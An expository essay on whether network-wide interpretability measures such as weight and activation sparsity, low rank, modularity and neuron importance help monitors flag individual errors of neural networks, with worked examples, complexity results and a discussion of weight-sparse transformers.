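# Do sparsity, low rank, modularity and neuron importance show whether a network's individual decisions can be monitored?

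## Four properties of a network, and the task of judging one decision

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its behavior depends on many adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets these automatically by making many small corrections based on example data. A trained network often works well without anyone knowing how, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out.

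Interpretability researchers often describe a whole network by a single figure: how many of its weights are zero, how few directions its internal states vary along, how neatly its wiring falls into groups, or how much each internal unit matters. They compute the figure once, from the weights or by averaging over many inputs, and tend to treat a good value as a sign that people can inspect the network. Judging a single output while the network runs, for example to decide whether that output is wrong, is a different task. It is not obvious that the network-wide figures help with it.

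### Weights, activations and layers

*Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a network as a chain of operations of the form y = f(x, w), where x is the input and w the weights. Most of these operations are layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and one layer's activations are the next layer's inputs.

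A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with the input. For example, a neuron might have three incoming connections with weights 0.8, −2 and 0. If the values arriving on them are 1, 0.5 and 3, the weighted sum is 0.8 − 1 + 0 = −0.2, and the ReLU sets the activation to zero. If the first value is 2 instead, the sum is 1.6 − 1 + 0 = 0.6, and the neuron is active. The third connection never affects this neuron because its weight is zero, but the neuron's activation can be zero for some inputs and positive for others.

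Much of the research concerns language models that use the transformer design. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions, and feedforward blocks, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each position separately and contain the units usually called "neurons". Training lowers the loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. A language model's decision is one next-token prediction or one finished answer.

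### Sparsity

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models under a limit on the number of nonzero weights. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, a weight sparsity of 99.9 per cent. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, so a sparse network has far fewer connections than a dense one of the same size.

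Researchers hope that having fewer connections will make circuits easier to find. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on some task, and the circuit's fidelity is how closely it does so. Gao and colleagues expect components with fewer connections in total to be easier to trace, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes the surviving weights as forming "compact, readable circuits". Gao and colleagues use the number of connections in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability, but they note that circuit size is only a proxy for it.

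Activation sparsity is the share of units that are inactive, either on one input or on average over many. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out that most current language models have replaced the ReLU with smoother functions, so their activations are often near zero but never exactly zero. Measuring sparsity in these models therefore requires choosing what counts as inactive. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) treats a neuron as removed for a forward pass, meaning one run of the network on one token, if its absolute activation is at or below a set threshold. Szatkowski and colleagues instead keep the largest activations until they make up a chosen fraction of the total absolute size, and count the rest as zero. If five neurons have activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and the fraction is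 0.8, the first two are enough to reach it, so the other three count as zero and the activation sparsity on that input is 60 per cent.

The limit can also be built into the network. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at any one position.

Researchers want sparse activity because of superposition. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread across many neurons, as long as only a few concepts are active at once. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher learns little from looking at it. Korznikov and colleagues argue that each neuron has to specialise if only a handful out of thousands may be active, and they write of transformers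 that are "highly sparse, and thus interpretable".

For a network without such a limit, researchers can train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on its activations. The SAE rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the original layer has neurons. Researchers train it to reconstruct the activations accurately from few features, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept. An SAE therefore gives a sparse description of a network whose own activations may not be sparse.

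### Low rank

Suppose a researcher runs a network on ten thousand inputs and each time records the activations of a layer with a thousand neurons. These activations form a cloud of ten thousand points in a thousand-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which this cloud is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is a principal component and accounts for a share of the total variance. In the loose sense common in this literature, the layer has low rank when a few components account for nearly all of the variance.

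A standard measure is the number of components needed to reach a given share of the variance, often 90 per cent. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) defines it as the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ 0.90,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the activation matrix after centring, in descending order, and each squared value is proportional to the variance along one component. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) gives the same kind of count the name rank₉₀, and puts beside it the participation ratio, which needs no cut-off: the square of the summed variances, divided by the sum of their squares. The participation ratio is 1 when one direction carries everything and equals the number of dimensions when all carry the same amount. For a layer with four components that hold 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent of the variance, the 90 per cent count is 3 and the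 participation ratio about 2.3.

The term also applies to weights. A weight matrix has low rank when every output it produces is a combination of the same few directions, however large the layer is.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) treats the component count, with a threshold close to 100 per cent, as the number of effective dimensions that a model uses. Having few dimensions is appealing because a person can plot a point's path through two or three but cannot follow it through a thousand. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* that low-rank recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each time step, are interpretable because their dynamics are tractable. For one class of these networks, they can list every fixed point, which is a state that the network stays in once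 it gets there. The computation this takes grows polynomially with the number of units, where it would otherwise grow exponentially. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) likewise describes "interpretable low-rank linear structures" in networks with several layers.

However, PCA never returns more directions than the layer has neurons, so it cannot give each concept in superposition its own direction.

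### Modularity

Modularity is how cleanly the graph of a network's weights splits into groups with strong links inside and weak links between. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn a simple network into such a graph by making each neuron a point and joining neurons in neighbouring layers by a line whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. They then divide the points into groups X₁, …, Xₖ and compute the normalized cut, or n-cut:

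n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ).

W(X, rest) is the total strength of the lines that leave a group. The volume, vol(X), adds up the strengths of all the lines at each neuron in the group, so a line between two members counts twice. If two groups are joined by lines with a total strength of 2, and their internal lines add up to 9 and 4, the volumes are 20 and 10, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/10 = 0.3. Every term lies between 0 and 1, and a low total means a modular network. Dividing by the volume also prevents a single weakly connected neuron from scoring well as its own group, because all of its lines leave the group and its term is therefore 1, the worst possible.

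Finding the best division is too slow for all but very small networks, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method, spectral clustering, to divide the network into twelve groups. Their measure uses only the learned weights, not the data or the activations.

They care about modularity because someone analysing a modular system can study each module separately and then combine the findings to understand the whole, as engineers do with machines and programs. "Modular" also has another meaning in machine learning, which can cause confusion. Scardapane and colleagues call a network modular when it switches whole components on or off depending on the input, and they count explainability among the benefits. This switching is closer to activation sparsity, and the n-cut does not measure it.

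### Neuron importance

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed value, running the rest of the network as usual and seeing what changes. Korznikov and colleagues set the activation to zero, while Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, which sets it to the neuron's average over a large body of data. The choice matters. If a neuron's activation is close to 3 on almost every input, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that rarely occurs, whereas setting it to 3 removes only the information the neuron carries about the particular input.

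The importance of a neuron is then the average change in loss that its ablation causes:

importance of neuron i = average over inputs x of [loss on x with i ablated − loss on x with the network intact].

A large positive value means the network does worse without the neuron. A value near zero means that removing it makes no difference on average. The same operation works on a single case. Korznikov and colleagues rank neurons by their effect on the probability of one word after one prompt. This ranking applies to that prompt and may differ from a ranking averaged over many prompts.

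Neuron importance is attractive because it might give a short list of neurons to watch, so that the rest could be ignored. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a circuit of about a hundred MLP neurons is enough to control a language model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, although they select the neurons using estimates from gradients, the slopes that training also uses.

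### Explaining, predicting and flagging

All four arguments are about making a network easier to read, but people want to read networks for several purposes, which the literature often fails to distinguish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories and universities, defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. That definition is broad, but elsewhere the review lists monitoring a system and predicting its behaviour in new situations as separate goals. It also distinguishes research on why a model made one particular decision from research on how a model solves a general class of problems.

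Explaining how a network works, predicting its output and flagging its errors are different goals, as a small task from Gao and colleagues helps to show. A language model is completing a line of code and has to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it. Explaining how the network does this means identifying the units that register the opening mark and tracing how that information reaches the end of the text. Predicting means looking at a new line of code and stating in advance which mark the model will produce. Flagging means judging whether the particular mark the model has just produced is wrong.

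A method can succeed at predicting a network's outputs, explaining them or flagging mistakes without succeeding at the other two. An exact copy of the network predicts every output, but it explains nothing and cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, because it makes the same mistakes. A simple rule that flags every low-confidence output may catch many mistakes without explaining anything. An explanation can help with flagging, for instance by showing which kinds of input would make the mechanism fail, but whether a given explanation does so must be tested.

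### Scores, thresholds and errors caught

A monitor is any procedure, automatic or human, that gives a score or a verdict on a single decision. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of monitorability from Guan and colleagues: "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The paper applies the definition to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but the wording doesn't restrict what a monitor may look at. Per-input monitorability applies the same idea to one decision at a time. It is how well a monitor can predict a stated fact about that decision from what is observable on that input.

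How hard it is to judge one decision depends on the property being checked. Bürger and colleagues distinguish properties of outcome (did the model cheat on this coding task?), of process (did it apply a certain theorem?) and of influence (did a hint in the prompt sway the answer?). Outcomes are often easy to check case by case, but influence is much harder. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 80 per cent of the time when the prompt contains a hint towards it, and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. By Bürger and colleagues' method, the hint swayed at least (80 − 30)/80, or about 63 per cent, of the hinted answers. The comparison cannot identify which ones, so it doesn't label any single decision in a way that could be used to test a monitor.

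Even judging whether an answer is wrong requires choosing what the judgment is for. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected error on an input into a part that no predictor could avoid, as with a scrawled digit that people read differently, and a part that a better model would have avoided, called the regret. A monitor should rank inputs by the sum of the two parts if it is used to hold back answers that are likely to be wrong, and by the regret alone if it is used to find gaps in what the model has learned. These rankings can differ, so a monitor that is ideal for one purpose may be poor for the other.

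Once the property is settled, an automatic monitor typically gives each decision a score and flags those that score above a threshold. The flag rate is the share of all decisions that it flags, and the errors caught are the share of wrong decisions that it flags. Suppose a network makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a monitor flags 100, including 30 of the wrong ones. The flag rate is 10 per cent and the monitor catches 60 per cent of the errors. It also raises 70 false alarms among the 950 correct decisions, a false-positive rate of about 7 per cent. Flagging 100 decisions at random would have caught about 5 errors. A lower threshold would catch more errors but raise more false alarms, and somebody has to check every flag.

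Researchers commonly compare monitors by their AUROC, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of errors caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns that the AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. In the example above, 30 of the 100 flags mark actual errors. If only 5 decisions in 1,000 were wrong, a monitor with the same AUROC, catch rate and false-positive rate would raise about 73 false alarms for every 3 errors it caught.

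The simplest monitor flags decisions where the network's output confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer, is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* proposed this method as the standard for other detectors to beat. It needs no access to the network's internals, so a monitor that does must perform better to be worth the extra work.

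The usual monitor of that kind is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a label. For a vector of activations h, it computes the score w·h + b, where w holds one learned weight per activation and b is a constant. If a probe predicts the label well, the activations contain information about the label, but the network may not use it.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applies these ideas to single tokens. He treats monitorability as the broad practical property and defines observability more narrowly, as how well a linear probe predicts the loss on a token beyond what output confidence and the overall size of the activations already explain. For ordinary text, he counts a token as an error when its loss is above the median. Half of all tokens are therefore errors, so a monitor that flags 20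 per cent of tokens can catch at most 40 per cent of the errors.

He also reports exclusive catches, the share of all errors that the probe flags but output confidence misses at the same flag rate. This figure can mislead, because even a monitor that flags decisions at random will catch some errors that another monitor misses. If output confidence had caught the 30 errors in the earlier example, a second monitor that picked 100 of the 1,000 decisions at random would still find about 2 of the remaining 20. Its exclusive catches would be 4 per cent of all errors, even though its flags gave no information about which decisions were wrong.

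## What a network-wide figure can and cannot imply about one input

Sparsity, rank, modularity and averaged importance each reduce a network to one number, and very different networks can have the same number. An average over inputs doesn't show how much each input contributed to it. A figure computed from the weights alone doesn't take the activations into account.

An average limits how many inputs can have values far above it. By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and its average is m, at most a fraction m/t of inputs can have a value of t or more. A network with 50 active units on average can therefore have 500 or more on at most one input in ten. But monitoring is usually meant to catch rare events, and if the network is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, all of its errors can be on inputs with 500 or more active units. Averaged neuron importance can also be low for a neuron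 that matters a lot on a few inputs. If removing a neuron adds 5 to the loss on one input in a thousand and nothing on the rest, its average importance is only 0.005.

### Equal averages, different inputs

Suppose two networks have 1,000 units each. Network A has 50 active units on every input. Network B has 41 on 99 per cent of inputs and 941 on the remaining 1 per cent. B's average is 0.99 × 41 + 0.01 × 941 = 50, so both networks have an average activation sparsity of 95 per cent. A person who inspects the active units will usually have slightly fewer to check in B, but on one input in a hundred they will have to check nearly the whole network. If B makes its errors on those inputs, its high average sparsity will not help the person catch them.

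An automatic monitor might still do better on B. If B makes errors on all the crowded inputs and no others, the monitor can catch every error without a false alarm by counting active units. In A the count is always 50, so it carries no information. If B's errors are instead spread evenly over all inputs, the count is useless in B too, and the average is still 50 in all these cases.

Some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) limit the number of active features on each input, while others limit only the average. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest features for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero, so no more than k are ever active. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, which fixes only the average number per input. In their tests, some inputs had a single active feature and others had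 more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens a text, where the activations hold little information. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK as an optimisation with a separate constraint for each input, and BatchTopK as one with a single constraint shared across the batch.

After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a single threshold and treat any feature above it as active. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this stops the result for one input from depending on the rest of the batch. But the threshold doesn't limit how many features can be active for one input. Giving up that limit let the method reconstruct the activations of two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, more accurately on average than TopK did, at an average of 32 active features. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people find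 the resulting features equally easy to interpret.

### Small variances and weak links

Low rank can mislead in a different way. Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates that vary independently, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 0.01. The second is negative when the decision is wrong and positive when it is right. The first principal component is then the first coordinate, which holds 100/100.01, or 99.99 per cent, of the variance. The layer needs one component to reach 90 per cent of the variance, and its participation ratio is 1.0002, so by either measure the layer's rank is about as low as it can be.

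A monitor that keeps only the first component scores an AUROC of 0.5, because that component has the same distribution for wrong and correct decisions. A monitor that keeps both components can score 1.0 by using the sign of the second. More labels would not help the first monitor, because the information that separates wrong decisions from correct ones is in the 0.01 per cent it discards.

Tembine (2026), in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, proves a general version. The theorem writes the data as a sum of components that are all independent of one another, and assumes that the label depends only on components that PCA discards. Then

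P(label | kept components) = P(label),

however much of the variance the kept components hold. The best classifier that uses them can do no better than give the same answer every time.

Tembine describes this as the worst case, and the assumptions are strong. PCA produces components that are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. In the example above, the first coordinate might tend to be further from zero, in either direction, when the decision is wrong. Its size would then help predict errors, even though the two coordinates could still be uncorrelated. The theorem therefore shows only that the error signal can be lost despite a high share of variance, not that it usually is.

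Trained networks show a milder form of the problem. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small MLP that learned to output two facts about each input, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). It got both right on all new inputs. Both facts played the same role in the last hidden layer, because the network computed each answer by linear classification of that layer's activations. Yet the easy fact explained over 50 per cent of the variance in those activations and the hard one only about 5 per cent. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy fact and no clear trace of the hard one.

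The experiment comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which measures a feature's share of variance by linear regression from the feature's values to the activations. Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard fact first narrowed it. A cut that keeps 90 per cent of the variance may discard up to 10 per cent, twice the hard fact's share, so it could remove a fact that the network uses on every input.

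There is also a theoretical argument in favour of rank. According to *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024), if a network's output doesn't vary with an irrelevant feature of the input, its activations won't either. This would explain why the rank of a trained layer often matches the number of dimensions in the problem. But the argument concerns directions with no variance, and a direction with a little variance may still matter. It also concerns relevance to the network's task, which differs from relevance to whether the network has just made a mistake. Measurements in GPT-2, covered in a later section, did find an error signal in low-variance directions.

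Modularity is measured here from the weights, but one group's effect on another for a given input also depends on the activations. Suppose a single link with weight 0.01 joins the two earlier groups of neurons, whose internal links had total strengths of 9 and 4. The volumes are then 18.01 and 8.01, so the n-cut is 0.01/18.01 + 0.01/8.01, or about 0.002, which is close to perfect. But if the neuron at the sending end has an activation of 1,000, the link contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the receiving neuron gets a sum of −4 from its own group, the ReLU would set it to zero without the link. With the link, its activation is 6, so the other group determines whether it is active on this input.

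If no activation could exceed M, a link with weight 0.01 could never contribute more than 0.01M. The n-cut includes no such cap, and the size of a weight in a ReLU network is partly arbitrary. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network computes exactly the same function. An outgoing link that had weight 10 now has weight 0.01, so the network looks more modular even though its decisions are the same on every input.

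### Limits that hold on every input

Some network-wide properties do bind each input. They are hard limits built into the network, where the figures above are averages or approximations.

The most direct network-wide limit on a single input is a cap on the number of active units. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, a person inspecting one MLP at one position has at most 8 nonzero activations to look at, whatever the text. The 8 active neurons can differ each time, though, and there are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 8 of the MLP's 8,192 neurons. A linear probe therefore still needs a weight for every neuron that might become active, and the cap alone does not reduce the number of labels needed to train it. The amount to inspect also grows with the number of MLPs and the length of the text, so a network with four such MLPs can produce 3,200 nonzero activations on a text of 100 tokens.

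A TopK sparse autoencoder describes each activation with at most k features, but this cap does not apply to the network itself. The part of the activation that those features fail to reconstruct can be small on one input and large on the next.

A small limit on the number of connections per neuron also holds on every input, because the weights don't change. If each neuron has at most c incoming connections, its value depends directly on at most c others. A probe that reads only those c values has c + 1 numbers to learn. The number of neurons that can affect a given neuron's value can grow by a factor of c with each earlier layer, so with five connections per neuron it can reach 5⁶ = 15,625 six layers back. Attention complicates this further in a transformer, because the network recalculates for each input how much information to move from each earlier position.

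Overall weight sparsity doesn't imply this limit. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections, and at 99.9 per cent sparsity it has 1,000 left. Each neuron might have one, or a single neuron might have all of them. Guaranteeing the limit requires capping the number of connections per neuron, not just the total.

Exact low rank ahead of a linear readout gives the strongest guarantee of the three. Suppose that a layer's activation h has d entries but always lies in the same r directions, so that h = Uz for a fixed matrix U and r coordinates z. If the next step is a linear map W, the output is

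Wh = (WU)z,

so the r coordinates determine it on every input. The same goes for a linear probe, because w·h + b = (Uᵀw)·z + b. Any score that a probe could calculate from all d activations, it can also calculate from the r coordinates. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, the probe has 6 numbers to learn instead of 1,001. The number of labels needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the saving can be large. None of this holds when the r directions contain merely 99.99 per cent of the variance, as the two-coordinate example shows.

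Ordinary language models have a low-rank property at their output that holds exactly for every input. The last step multiplies an activation vector with d entries by a fixed matrix to get the logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates a probability for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states as a theorem that the logits for every input lie in the same space of at most d dimensions, although there are v of them. For GPT-2 Small, d is 768 and v is 50,257.

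The limit on rank applies to every input, and right and wrong answers lie in the same space, so the limit can't be used to tell them apart. It also doesn't restrict the answers much. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the limit prevents a model from matching some probability distributions exactly but doesn't constrain which token the model gives the highest probability.

It also matters that the readout is linear. Many transformers apply LayerNorm, which rescales the whole activation vector to a standard size, just before the readout. A simplified version would divide the vector by its length and then pass it to a readout that uses only the first coordinate. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and gives 0.6, while (3, 0) has length 3 and gives 1. Changing the second coordinate changes the output even though the readout uses only the first.

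*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons that work this way in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. They write mostly into directions to which the readout gives almost no weight, and affect the output by changing how much LayerNorm scales everything else. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this explanation by ablating the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. The entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, fell by more than 3 per cent, while the loss changed by only 0.1 per cent. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither. Dropping these low-weight directions before LayerNorm could therefore remove part of what sets the model's output confidence, which is the quantity the simplest monitor uses.

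Even when a limit holds on every input, the remaining quantities may not mean anything. In the low-rank case, a researcher can rotate the r coordinates freely and adjust the readout to match without changing any output, so there is no reason for any one coordinate to correspond to a concept. Meaningful quantities may also fail to reveal errors. For example, a classifier might have one unit for "cat" and one for "dog", with exactly one of them active on each picture, always with the value 1. If the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time whichever unit is active, a person can easily see which answer it gave but learns nothing about whether that answer is wrong.

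### The cost of explaining one decision

A linear probe needs only one multiplication per activation to score a decision. But judging a decision by understanding it requires an explanation of that decision, and computer scientists have compared how much computation it takes to find one with how much it takes to explain the whole model.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies classifiers that take n binary features and output 0 or 1. A set of features is a local sufficient reason for an input if fixing those features at their values in that input guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. It is a global sufficient reason if it is a local sufficient reason for every possible input.

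Take a classifier with three features that outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), any two features form a sufficient reason, so there are three minimal local reasons. The only global sufficient reason is the set of all three features, because each one decides the outcome on some input. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, and that it consists of the features that affect the output on at least one input. But the number of minimal local reasons can grow as 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features. For a classifier with 20 features that outputs 1 when at least 10 of them are 1, the input with all ones has 184,756 minimal local reasons.

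The results cover perceptrons, which are linear models that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold; free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees and never test the same feature twice on a path; and neural networks, specifically MLPs with ReLU units. Besides sufficient reasons, the results cover necessary features, which belong to every sufficient reason, and redundant features, which one can remove from any sufficient reason and leave it sufficient. They also cover computing, when some features are fixed, the share of ways to fill in the rest that leave the output unchanged.

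| Task | Linear, one input | Linear, whole model | Trees, one input | Trees, whole model | Neural networks, one input | Neural networks, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | coNP | P | P | coNP | coNP |
| Is there one with at most k features? | P | coNP | NP | P | Σ₂ᵖ | coNP |
| Is a feature redundant? | coNP | coNP | coNP | P | Π₂ᵖ | coNP |
| Is a feature necessary? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP |
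| Count the completions | #P | #P | P | P | #P | #P |

P means that an algorithm can solve the task in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Every other entry means that the task is among the hardest in that class. Tasks marked NP or coNP have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are one level higher, and tasks marked with them are believed to be hard even for a machine that could solve coNP problems instantly. #P is the counting counterpart of NP.

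Explaining one decision can be easier or harder than explaining the whole model, depending on the model and the task. For linear models, both tasks about sufficient reasons are strictly easier for one input. Each feature contributes its weight times its value to the decision, so an algorithm can start with the features that most support the decision and stop once the rest can no longer change the outcome. For the whole model, it would have to consider every input. For trees and neural networks, finding a smallest sufficient reason and identifying redundant features are strictly harder for one input than for the whole model. All these comparisons rest on the usual assumption that the complexity classes are different.

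Explaining all of a model's decisions at once can be easier than explaining one, because the global answer is coarser. A global sufficient reason is, by definition, also a sufficient reason for each input, so in a tree the easily found global answer correctly explains every decision. It may be much longer than necessary. For the 20-feature classifier, it lists all 20 features, while a smallest local explanation needs only 10. Finding the short explanation for a particular input is the hard part. In a neural network, finding the smallest global reason takes a number of checks proportional to n, each of them a coNP problem that specialised verification software can attempt. Bassan and colleagues expect the local version to need exponentially many checks.

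One of the tasks in the table, checking whether a feature is necessary for a decision, is local and takes little compute for a neural network. It only requires flipping that feature and running the network again. This assumes that features are 0 or 1. Most of the results carry over to continuous inputs, but this task becomes NP-complete for neural networks because there are infinitely many values to try, and the counting task is no longer defined.

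A guarantee for every possible input is very strict, so *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) requires only that the output stay the same with probability at least δ when the features outside the explanation vary at random. The global version averages this probability over all inputs, which gives a network-wide figure.

Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that fixing another feature never lowers the average probability that a classifier's output stays the same when the remaining features vary, although it can lower that probability for a single input. One example is a classifier with two features that outputs 0 on (1, 0) and 1 on the other three inputs, with all four equally likely. For the input (1, 1), the probability is 0.75 with no features fixed and 0.5 with the first feature fixed, making the explanation worse. The average over the four inputs rises from 0.625 to 0.75.

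Because of this regularity, a simple method can find a global explanation from which no feature or group of features can be removed. The method starts with all the features and removes one at a time for as long as the average stays at or above δ. For neural networks and ensembles of trees, it takes polynomial time if the average runs over a fixed dataset. For a single decision tree, it does so if the average can be calculated in polynomial time, which is the case when the features are independent. In the same settings, no polynomial-time algorithm finds such an explanation for one input unless P = NP.

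The difference is even larger when the goal is to find the smallest possible explanation. With a fixed dataset and independent features, a related method finds a global explanation within a constant factor of the smallest size. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest size for a single input to a neural network or an ensemble of trees.

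A global explanation that is easy to compute may be of little use for a particular input. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 on 95 per cent of inputs. If no features are fixed and all are resampled, the output stays the same with an average probability of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. An empty explanation therefore meets a global threshold of δ = 0.9. But for inputs on which the classifier outputs 0, the probability is only 0.05. The global guarantee is therefore no help to a monitor that is meant to judge those inputs.

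In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study circuits inside MLPs. They call a circuit local if it reproduces the network's output on a given set of inputs, and global if it does so on every possible input. Many versions of the search for a small circuit are NP-hard. The local and global versions can also differ in difficulty, which Adolfi and colleagues use to help explain why some circuits match the network on the tested inputs but fail on others. It is possible to find, in polynomial time, a circuit with at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it, though the circuit may also contain neurons it doesn't need.

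These are worst-case results, and a network with a suitable structure may be easier to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that most of the explanation problems it studies are NP-hard in general, but that some become tractable when the explanation is small, the model has few rules or its trees have a restricted structure. A property of the whole model can therefore make single decisions easier to explain. Not every simplification has this effect, since Adolfi and colleagues show that the search for circuits can remain hard even in shallow networks.

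## Networks trained to be sparse

Explaining a network is hard in the worst case, but some networks may have a structure that makes them easier to explain, and researchers can train networks to have it. The strongest evidence that this helps comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code and worked out how these models perform a few small tasks.

### Training with most weights at zero

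The models follow the design of GPT-2, usually with eight layers. Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps is the same for every matrix and shrinks steadily over the first half of training, from all of the weights to a final target of about one in 1,000 for the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return later, because the procedure still computes updates for every weight, and a large enough update brings it back.

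The procedure also avoids leaving a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, to reduce the risk that the neuron stops responding to anything. A guarantee for every input would need a maximum number of nonzero weights per neuron, which this rule does not set.

The models' activations are also somewhat sparse. In most places where a layer reads, processes or writes information, the models keep only the largest quarter of the activations. Gao and colleagues found that this mild limit helped, but that a much stricter one gave a worse trade-off between the model's performance and the size of its circuits.

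### Finding a circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. One is the quotation-mark task. In another, the model has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python code adds to each differently. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it.

The units of a circuit, or nodes, are neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Each node gets an adjustable number, its mask. If the number is positive, the node works as usual. Otherwise the method mean-ablates it. A second round of training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, so as to minimise

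loss on the task + c × number of nodes kept,

where c sets the price of a node. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump, with no slope for the training to follow, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. Gao and colleagues then choose the cut-off at which the circuit just reaches a target loss. The usual target is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. They measure the circuit's size by its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

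One study compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. When the researchers ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell sharply. The circuits were therefore sufficient for the tasks and important to the full model.

The same set of masks applies to every prompt in a task and every position in the text. When announcing the work, Gao and colleagues called the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent" and considered this an advantage because one explanation covers a whole task. But it also means a circuit is the same size on prompts the model gets right as on those it gets wrong, so a monitor can't use circuit size to distinguish them.

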